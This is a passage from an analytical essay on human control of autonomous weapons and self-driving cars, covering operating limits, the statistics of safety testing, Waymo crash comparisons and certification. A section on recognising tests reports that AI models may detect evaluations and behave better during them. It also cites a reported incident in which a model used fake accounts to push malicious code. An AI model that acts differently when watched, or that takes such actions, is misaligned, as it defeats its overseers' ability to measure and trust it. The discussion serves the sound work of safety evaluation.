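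The medical comparison also involves informed consent. A patient's directive loses validity if doctors gave the patient misleading information, and Devitt thinks a commander who received only part of the facts is likewise not fully responsible. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) lists several ways users can fall short of this demanding condition, including poor training, overconfidence in the system's accuracy, and too little knowledge of where it will operate.

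Devitt also reports a serious problem with her model, the advance care directive. These directives have helped some patients, but much research has found that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens later. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement.

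But medical directives also run into trouble when circumstances change, not just when patients change their minds, and changing circumstances affect machines too. A doctor or relative who reads a patient's directive at the bedside can see when the situation isn't the one the patient imagined. No one is there to make that check when a weapon reaches its target.

### One target or a whole class

Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between naming a target and defining a class of targets, if the information is equally good in both cases. For example, an operator might target someone who is in known enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Alternatively, a base-defence system might engage anyone inside a set area, or "box", who meets the same four conditions. Davidovic would require a person to confirm each target if that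 made the system work better, but otherwise doubts that there is a moral reason to.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends heavily on "equally good". An operator looking at one person may notice a fifth fact that matters, whereas a definition contains only the facts its author thought to include. An operator who mistakes a drainpipe for a rocket launcher may also realise the error before the next decision, but a system with the same flaw in its definition will repeat the error with everyone who carries a drainpipe. Finally, the operator has current information, while information about the box gets older every minute after launch.

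### What a time limit achieves

Suppose that civilians enter an otherwise empty area at an average rate of 0.05 arrivals per hour, or one every 20 hours. If the arrivals are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one arrival within *t* hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-0.05t}$$

The table compares this with an area where the rate is ten times as high.

| Time the weapon is active | 0.05 arrivals per hour | 0.5 arrivals per hour |
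|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 39% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 45% | 99.8% |

These are the chances that somebody enters, not that the weapon hits them. Still, to keep the chance of an arrival down to 1% at the lower rate, a user would have to stop after 12 minutes. If the higher rate applied instead, perhaps because fighting elsewhere had driven families onto the road, a user who had planned for the lower one would face nearly the same chance of an arrival in one hour as they had expected in twelve.

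Splitting a long flight into shorter ones helps protect civilians if the user checks the area again before each one. The split alone doesn't change the total risk of an arrival, which is 45% for both a single twelve-hour flight and twelve one-hour flights in a row. A civilian who enters at a random moment during the long flight, and stays, is in danger for six hours on average. If an hourly check reliably finds newcomers and the user then holds the weapon back, the average falls to half an hour. A time limit that users can renew without fresh information therefore achieves very little. The ICRC (2022) similarly supports limits on duration, area and scale to enable human judgement about a specific attack.

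At the lower rate, an arrival within a week is almost certain. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and they can stay active for years. Whoever lays a mine chooses its location and, by choosing the fuse, the type of target, but often sets no limit on how long it stays active. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) therefore calls for control over when and for how long a weapon is used, as well as where.

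The formula also assumes that people arrive by chance, which is too optimistic in war. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can quickly move a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to one near a school or hospital. A Harpy would detect the same signal in either place.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on that formation, and it is unclear whether the approval covers searching for single tanks nearby. An abort condition could settle this by sending the drones home if they do not find the tanks together. But an enemy who learned of the condition could defeat every attack by scattering.

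### Surrender and injury

Planners can at least foresee that a formation may scatter, but everything a person might do is much harder to foresee. The laws of war forbid attacks on anyone who is surrendering or is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness, and whether a soldier is protected can change in seconds.

A soldier who walks towards the base in Davidovic's example to surrender, with his launcher still on his shoulder, meets all four of her conditions. The system's designers could add an exception for raised hands, but he may need his hands to hold the launcher. They could add another for people who lie still, but a wounded soldier may be crawling towards the base for help. Each exception covers only a case that somebody has thought of, and the ICRC argues that people in war can move and behave in an infinite number of ways. It says this makes it difficult, if not impossible,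 to reconcile generalised target profiles with the law's protection of people.

Human beings also misread surrenders, and an artillery crew firing from miles away will not see one at all. Few people would blame the crew if someone raised his hands after the shell was fired. But the comparison with ordinary weapons weakens as the delay between launch and impact grows. A shell may be in flight for a minute, while a Harpy NG can search for nine hours.

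The ICRC proposes using autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. Missiles, military radars and warships qualify because they are military by nature. A house or a lorry becomes a lawful target only through its use or intended use, and can lose that status when the use changes. People don't qualify. But limiting targets to objects doesn't fully exclude people, because a warship has a crew, and the crew may surrender. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter about targets with people inside. They want a person to approve each one, even on the high seas or in a desert, partly to check whether anyone there is out of the fight.

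### A ban in disguise?

Amoroso and Tamburrini think human control must catch failures that engineered safeguards miss, keep someone open to criminal charges, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They hold that limits on where and when a weapon operates serve these purposes only if they are tight enough that targeting decisions can reliably be traced to a person. A salvo at a specific line of tanks that an operator has already identified meets this test.

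Amoroso and Tamburrini are less happy with the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets within a "kill box". It cannot loiter, so its operator must be convinced that there are valid targets in the box. But the missile selects among them, so Amoroso and Tamburrini think a link is missing from the chain of decisions, although they call the case borderline. They add that an early version, which could only work this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that people could pick out targets with a laser.

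The ICRC is somewhat more permissive, on legal grounds. It treats each time a weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, but holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user can make the legal judgement beforehand. The user must then vouch for the legality of every possible strike, over the whole area and period, and allow for foreseeable changes. Only strict limits make this possible, and the ICRC wants a treaty to require them alongside human supervision.

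Wood replies that those who demand control over individual attacks are proposing a "ban in disguise". Their rule would forbid every off-the-loop weapon, including missile defences that few people object to. It might even forbid ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when each one strikes. He acknowledges that Human Rights Watch openly calls for a ban.

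His charge is fair against an absolute rule, but Amoroso and Tamburrini don't propose one. They would let purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome engage incoming rockets, as long as a person supervises and can veto. But a mass attack like the one on the ship in the earlier example leaves no time for a considered veto. They admit that faster weapons will turn supervision into a formality. When that happens, they must either accept a missile defence because of the limits set before its use or forbid it.

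Wood agrees that responsible use requires narrow limits in space and time. Much of the remaining dispute is about how narrow those limits must be, and neither side gives a figure.

Existing practice doesn't settle the question. Wood says that missile defences often need nobody in or on the loop, but the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can intervene, and that most operate only where civilians are absent. If the ICRC is right, the wide acceptance of these weapons is weak evidence that limits alone are enough, because nearly all of them also have a supervisor. Mines, the clearest case of limits without a supervisor, have a terrible record.

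Practice may also be loosening. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026).

### Roads, weather and refunds

A driverless car's operating limits, which engineers call its *operational design domain*, are the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which its maker allows it to drive itself. In some ways they are easier to set than a weapon's. Roads don't move, rain is usually forecast, and few people on the road are trying to trick the car. By contrast, the ICRC lists hacking and deception among the reasons autonomous systems are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

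Many military limits work by keeping civilians away from the weapon, but a car in a city has to drive among them. If people step into the road ahead of it ten times an hour on average, the chance that someone does so during a half-hour trip is over 99%. Restricting the car to certain streets or times of day can't remove the need to respond to pedestrians, though keeping it off icy roads makes the right response easier.

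Conditions can also change during a trip. A car that meets unexpected fog can usually slow down and pull over, whereas a missile defence that stops firing lets the missile through. But stopping a car can be unsafe, for instance in a tunnel or on a level crossing. The car also has to detect that it has left its permitted conditions, perhaps with the same cameras that the fog has impaired. The ICRC (2019) notes that industry standards for self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and industrial robots require operational constraints together with supervision or a fail-safe, so civilian engineers don't rely on limits alone either.

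Software that has no location needs limits on what it does and how often. If a shop lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to £50 each, and no more than 20 a day, the agent's mistakes with refunds can cost the shop at most £1,000 a day. As long as the agent cannot get around them, these limits protect the shop more reliably than any estimate of the agent's accuracy. They work because the limit and the harm are both measured in pounds. An employer could also cap how many job applicants its software rejects each day, but the cap would not make any of those rejections fair.

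## Can testing show that a system is fit to act alone?

A daily cap on refunds limits what an agent's mistakes can cost, but a missile battery or a car can do serious harm within any limits that leave it useful. Whoever releases such a system needs to know how often it will go wrong within those limits. Testing is the obvious way to find out, but it takes many more tests than most people expect.

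### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes all of its *n* tests. If it fails at a true rate *p*, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual convention is to find the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

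When a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, and it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

The system's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but 300 tests are too few to show it. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers need three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need about 4.7 million tests. The tests must also differ in ways that could affect whether the system fails, because driving down the same empty street 300 times is closer to one test than to 300.

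### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is ten years old. In 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *C* is the required confidence and *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the necessary distance with no deaths at all is

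$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Showing that self-driving cars have a death rate no worse than that of human drivers would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release, and would need other kinds of evidence.

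Aerospace engineers met the same obstacle earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the report mentions neither of two aerospace papers published almost 25 years before it.

The formula still holds, but the distance is now achievable. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It drove most of those miles after opening its taxis to the public, so other people on those streets were part of the test whether they wanted to be or not.

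### The driverless-taxi record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The figures imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. The table lists injury crashes by type, regardless of fault.

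| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after a first collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
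| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the serious ones. The second interval is wider because it depends on only three crashes. Neither interval allows for errors in the human figures, which are the harder part of the comparison.

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Its analysts take human crashes from police records and mileage from official data, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. They don't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage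 by the hour. Waymo's staff describe the method in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

A company has an interest in how such a comparison turns out. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had reported even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report more serious crashes, so the researchers read the incident descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes left after they removed duplicates and irrelevant cases. Sixty-four of those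 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody driving.

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference.

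The two analyses give similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but the underlying rates differ widely. Waymo's analysts put the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's at 0.67, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.49 and 0.28. The percentages are close because both rates are lower in the second analysis, which counted fewer minor crashes. Comparing Waymo's higher figure for itself with the IIHS's lower figure for people still gives a reduction of 55%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts any alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-reported injuries in human ones, which makes it a useful worst case.

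Both analyses rely on mileage that Waymo supplied, which leaves some doubt about the results. Nearly half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were also empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't fully explain the lower injury rate, because Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and airbags inflate in empty cars too.

The results also cover only one company. American regulators require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash far too often.

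### Fatal crashes

Crash data do not yet show whether driverless taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles the taxis drove. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

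The longer record includes a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the death has to count because the human figures also include drivers who weren't at fault. By Kalra and Paddock's test, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

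But the national death rate is a poor match for city streets. At the human rate Teoh and colleagues found, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If only one of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, the difference from six would be statistically significant. If two were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have that few about 6% of the time, and if all three were, about 15%. Whether the difference is significant therefore depends on one or two crashes. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

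A 95% fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, because a rare fault could still cause a small number of deadly crashes.

### Simulation and staged scenarios

Rare events take a long time to encounter on the road, so developers create them. In scenario testing, they pick a situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and run it many times with different speeds, distances and lighting. They can do this on a closed track with dummies or, much more cheaply, in a simulator.

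The saving can be enormous. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out close in front of a car once every 10,000 miles, and that the software avoids a collision in all of 30,000 simulated encounters. By the rule of three, it fails in at most one encounter in 10,000. Multiplying the two figures gives at most one such collision per 100 million miles. To show the same thing on the road, the car would need 300 million miles without hitting anyone in this way. A developer can repeat the calculation for other situations and add up the results:

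$$\text{failures per mile} = \sum_i (\text{encounters of type } i \text{ per mile}) \times (\text{chance of failure in each})$$

Every term in the sum depends on facts from outside the simulator. If pedestrians really step out every 1,000 miles, the bound is ten times worse. If the simulated cameras never face a low sun, even a million runs can't establish how safely the system drives west at dusk. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list. Track tests help with the cameras, because engineers can stage the same encounter on the track and in the simulator and compare the results. Only driving on real roads can show how often each situation occurs and reveal those missing from the list.

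Waymo has used simulation to study the question it can't answer from its mileage. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software driving each vehicle in turn. The software avoided every crash when driving the vehicle that had started it, and 82% when driving the other vehicle. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat people's worst mistakes. But the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

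A 2023 crash shows why that matters. A vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise, and the Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian along the road. Few human drivers would have driven on with someone under the car. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month.

### When use stops resembling the tests

All of these calculations assume that the future will be like the tests, and several things can make that false.

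**Unfamiliar conditions** are the most ordinary of them. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not prepared the cars for those sites, although Tucson.com found no crashes of that kind in the Phoenix data. Waymo's published record also includes almost no driving in snow, so it offers little guidance about a winter in Minneapolis. Operating limits help because a developer can restrict the system to conditions it has already met and add new ones one at a time.

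Adversaries are a harder problem for testing, because they look for a system's weaknesses. Suppose a missile defence stops 99% of the approaches that its testers try. It would miss one in a hundred attacks chosen at random from those approaches, but an enemy who discovers which approach gets through will use it every time, and the failure rate will be close to 100%. Armed forces should pay a team to attack their own system, because it will find weaknesses that random trials would miss. But when the team stops finding weaknesses, testers still can't estimate a failure rate, since nobody knows how the team's ingenuity compares with the enemy's.

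**Software updates** make it unclear which version of a system the test results apply to. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, as researchers have usually done with earlier safety technology, because splitting them would leave too few for each. It had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 17 million a month in the first half of 2026. If a release ran for one month without a serious crash, the upper bound on its rate of serious crashes would be about 0.18 per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.21. A fault that caused many minor injuries would show up within weeks, but one that caused a death every 50 million miles could go unnoticed through several releases.

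Developers can rerun their old scenarios on each new release, which catches faults that those scenarios trigger. They can also install a release on a few cars first. Both are sensible, but neither makes the old software's full record count as evidence about the new software.

**Recognising the test** is a newer problem. Some systems can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this crudely a decade ago, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but an AI model may learn something like it in training without anyone intending it.

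According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 on an incident in its own testing. Newer models had behaved better than the one involved, but the institute and the developer disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. The institute already measures such awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models, working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, would undermine safety research, and measured how far the models were aware of being evaluated. They found no confirmed sabotage.

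If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 of 300 clean tests could have revealed a fault, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, a clean record of any length is compatible with any failure rate. Testers therefore have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or watch what the model does in real use.

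### Why war is harder to test for

Driving is close to ideal for testing. The task is much the same every day, millions of people do it where others can count the crashes, and hardly anyone on the road is trying to make the car fail. A missile defence system is harder to test because years may pass before it faces a real attack.

If the Patriot batteries in Iraq had handled all nine ballistic missiles they faced without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate would still have been 28%. (So few trials require the exact formula instead of 3/*n*.) The 41,000 friendly flights in the same campaign are a much larger sample. If the software had tracked all of them without a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would have been about one in 14,000 flights.

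Armed forces can collect evidence of this second kind in peacetime by letting a system classify ordinary air traffic with its launchers switched off. This would teach them a good deal about how often it mistakes friends for enemies, though less about how often it does so when radios and transponders fail, and almost nothing about how well it stops a real attack. They have to test that in staged trials against imitations of enemy weapons, and an enemy who sees the system in action can change those weapons within months.

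Staged trials can still catch faults that nobody would have put in a simulator. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes a realistic trial of the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun of the 1980s, in which the gun mistook the exhaust fans on a latrine for enemy aircraft and fired at them. The Pentagon cancelled the gun. In 1983, Congress had created an independent office, known as DOT&E, to oversee such trials after the armed services had rushed weapons past realistic testing. The office reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of every major weapons programme.

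### American weapons testing since 2025

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for realistic testing, which requires enough people to do it and check it. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, to cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30, keep no more than 15 military personnel, and end its contractor support within a week. At its peak the office oversaw more than 260 programmes. With that many programmes, a staff of 45, the most the order allows, would have nearly six per person.

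Jones presents the order as an opportunity. Programme managers had long complained that the testing office asked for new tests late and without explaining what evidence would satisfy it, and he hopes that continuous testing throughout development can replace a final examination. He also cites a 2015 finding that weakens the case for the cuts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the testing office had significant disputes with fewer than 10% of programmes, and that these usually added only modest costs. In the few serious cases, such as the F-35 fighter, the auditors thought the testing office's concerns were valid.

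In November 2025 the Secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight further and streamline test requirements to field weapons faster. By then the Senate had proposed a separate testing route, at first for software-heavy programmes. Under this route, the office would lose its power to approve plans in advance but gain open access to the raw test data. This arrangement could suit software that changes every few weeks, if enough analysts remain to read the data.

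GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examined whether the Pentagon's testing policies follow the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, use "digital twins" (virtual copies of a product, kept matched to the real one) and ask users for their views throughout. GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases, but found them largely missing from the policies that govern most weapons spending. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Oakley (2026) presented the same findings for GAO in April, also under the title *Weapon Systems Testing*.

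GAO was mainly concerned with delay. The 79 major programmes it had reviewed were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable weapon, and GAO thought testing was often blamed for problems that began with unrealistic plans. It did not examine autonomous weapons in particular, and it had finished its analysis before the November order. It advised bringing testers in earlier, which takes more of their time at the start of a programme. A smaller oversight office will find that harder to check.

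### Better than which human?

Even a perfect measurement needs a pass mark, and the usual proposal is that a machine should do better than a human. That standard depends heavily on which human is chosen. Kalra and Paddock reported that drunk driving played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing all of those crashes from the human record, and ignoring the small share of miles that drunk people drive, would lower the benchmark from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.64. The distance a car would have to drive without a death to show that it meets the benchmark would then rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million.

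Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare automated driving with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. The first comparison suits a government that wants to know what happens to a city when robotaxis replace some of its traffic. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober professional driver in a new car has reason to prefer the second.

For Waymo, the choice of which drivers to compare it with may not matter much. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that Waymo's rate of injury claims over 25 million miles was 92% lower than that of drivers overall and 90% lower than that of people in the newest cars. A careful driver with half the average rate of injury crashes would still have nearly three times Waymo's rate. For a system only slightly better than average, whether it passed would depend on the choice.

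Some researchers would let such a system pass. *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND study, modelled what happens if a country waits for nearly perfect self-driving cars before allowing them on its roads. Waiting for large safety gains did not save lives in the long term in any of its scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. The reasoning is that cars already better than the average driver start saving lives at once, and improve faster once they are in wide use.

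It is hard to know whether a car is slightly safer than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a fleet has a death rate 10% below the human one would take about 22 billion miles of driving, or more than a century at Waymo's pace in early 2026. A government that followed the RAND advice would therefore have to release cars without knowing whether they were safer than human drivers. That might still be worth the risk, but only if the government could withdraw the cars quickly when early results were bad.

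An average can also hide who bears the risk. In a hypothetical city, 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year. Driverless cars cut deaths in cars to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrians, who gained nothing from the change, die twice as often. Phil Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls this "risk transfer" and lists it with negligent driving among the concentrations of risk that an overall rate hides. Driving past a stopped school bus, for example, is unacceptable even if the car's average safety record is excellent.

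Waymo's figures show no such transfer so far, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, but small samples can't rule it out. In the IIHS data, the crash rate with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

The head of the state road safety officials' association complains of the opposite unfairness in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point about total deaths. But we can demand that a car never make certain gross errors without demanding that it never crash, as we already do with human drivers.

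Comparisons between software and human crews are easier to bias in war, deliberately or not. Software could do better than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, which had no working radio link, and still do worse than a properly equipped crew. A fairer trial would give the same recorded radar tracks, including those of damaged friendly aircraft and decoys, to the software alone, to a properly equipped crew, and to the two together. If the software beat only crews without a radio link, that would be a reason to give crews working radios rather than to let the software act alone.

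## Can standards and certification take over?

After a trial compares software with a properly equipped crew, somebody still has to decide whether the results are good enough, which uses they justify and when to withdraw permission. *Certification* is a formal finding, usually by a third party or regulator, that a system meets a stated standard. Like an operating limit, it moves human judgment to before the system is used.

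Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants certification to replace meaningful human control over weapons. She sets out this idea, "meaningful human certification", in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

### Cummings's two layers

In the first layer, senior commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions under which it remains so. In the second, manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them would prove that the weapon identifies the target and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. They would also have to meet international standards that nobody has written yet and show that the weapon resists hacking. Cummings would also abolish the indemnity that protects American manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

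She bases her argument on two accidents in which people made every decision. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the mistake.

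In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died. Somebody on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that helped cause the accident.

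The embassy was the kind of fixed target that planners have days or weeks to study. A pilot on such a mission is busy flying and watching for enemy missiles, so Cummings thinks the most meaningful control comes earlier, when a senior official approves the target. A Tomahawk cruise missile can then carry out the strike. It navigates by matching the images it takes with stored ones, without machine learning, and in her view it already passes the second layer for buildings and bridges. The helicopters were moving and unexpected targets. People make mistakes about such targets under time pressure, but she thought the software of 2019 would make more.

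Certification might not have prevented either accident. A Tomahawk would have hit the embassy too. Cummings accepts that commanders will make mistakes in the first layer, but answers that it is at least clear who made them. This helps assign responsibility more than it improves safety. To improve safety, the first layer would need its own standard, such as an independent check of all coordinates against a current list of embassies and hospitals.

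A weapon that recognised aircraft better than a pilot might not have shot down the helicopters. But news of the clearance also never reached the people with the missiles, and a test of recognition alone would have missed this. To find that failure, a certifier would have had to examine how the aircraft, controllers and radios worked together.

Cummings admits that her second layer was not yet possible when she wrote, because nobody had worked out how to certify that a learning system does a complex, safety-critical task better than a person. A network that recognised a school bus in a normal position could misidentify it in an unusual one, and engineers couldn't predict when this would happen. She therefore left moving targets to people for the time being. She thinks there will be an obligation to use software if it ever proves better than people.

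Part of this has changed. Image recognition has improved, and regulators have found that they can approve some learning systems without predicting individual errors. They define the task narrowly, measure how often the system fails at it, and restrict its use to the conditions they tested. American regulators had already done this for an eye test the year before Cummings wrote. Britain has since passed a law on driverless cars, and the EU has passed one on high-risk AI in general. An unexpected target on a battlefield is still about the hardest case for this method, because nobody can keep the conditions the same as in the test.

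Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call what Cummings wants *indirect control*, meaning justified trust in how a system will perform, as opposed to a person's power to override it. They studied American policy documents from 2012 to 2018 and found that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already put most of its emphasis on design and testing, and that the Department of Transportation no longer assumed a human driver. They examined what officials required, but not whether it worked.

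### From standard to certificate

Regulators follow roughly the same steps for aircraft, medical devices and cars:

1. Somebody writes a standard, which states what the system must do, how well, and in what circumstances.
2. The developer collects evidence that the system meets it, from tests, simulations and design records.
3. An assessor who did not build the system examines the evidence and may run further tests.
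4. The assessor refuses permission or grants it, usually with conditions, such as certain roads or one model of camera.
5. The developer reports accidents and applies again after significant changes. The assessor can suspend or withdraw permission.

The fourth step separates certification from much of what companies now call AI governance. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) objects that risk frameworks and management standards check whether a company followed good procedures. A hospital can buy from a company with excellent procedures and still not know whether it may use a particular system on a particular ward. He proposes a digital certificate that would show whether a system may be used in a specific setting, with an expiry date and a public record of any revocation.

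In his scheme, an assessor scores each use of a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. The system must reach the threshold on all five, so the scales for risk and third-party effects have to run backwards, with a high score meaning little harm. If the threshold is 70, a system that scores 95 on four of them and 40 on control fails, even though its average is 84. This rule is sensible, because being easy to audit doesn't make up for a lack of human control. But there is no agreed way to put a number on alignment, and a precise threshold is of little use if assessors have to guess the score.

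### Safety cases

For complex systems, the evidence in the second step is often a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

The developer of a driverless car might start by claiming that the car is safe enough to carry passengers in central Phoenix in dry weather. The developer then divides this into narrower claims about pedestrians, braking, sensor failures and so on, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each one. An assessor can challenge any part of the argument, for example by asking whether anyone tested the cameras in low sun.

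This suits systems that no single test can clear, because it can combine simulation, track tests and road driving. But long arguments are fragile. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are is

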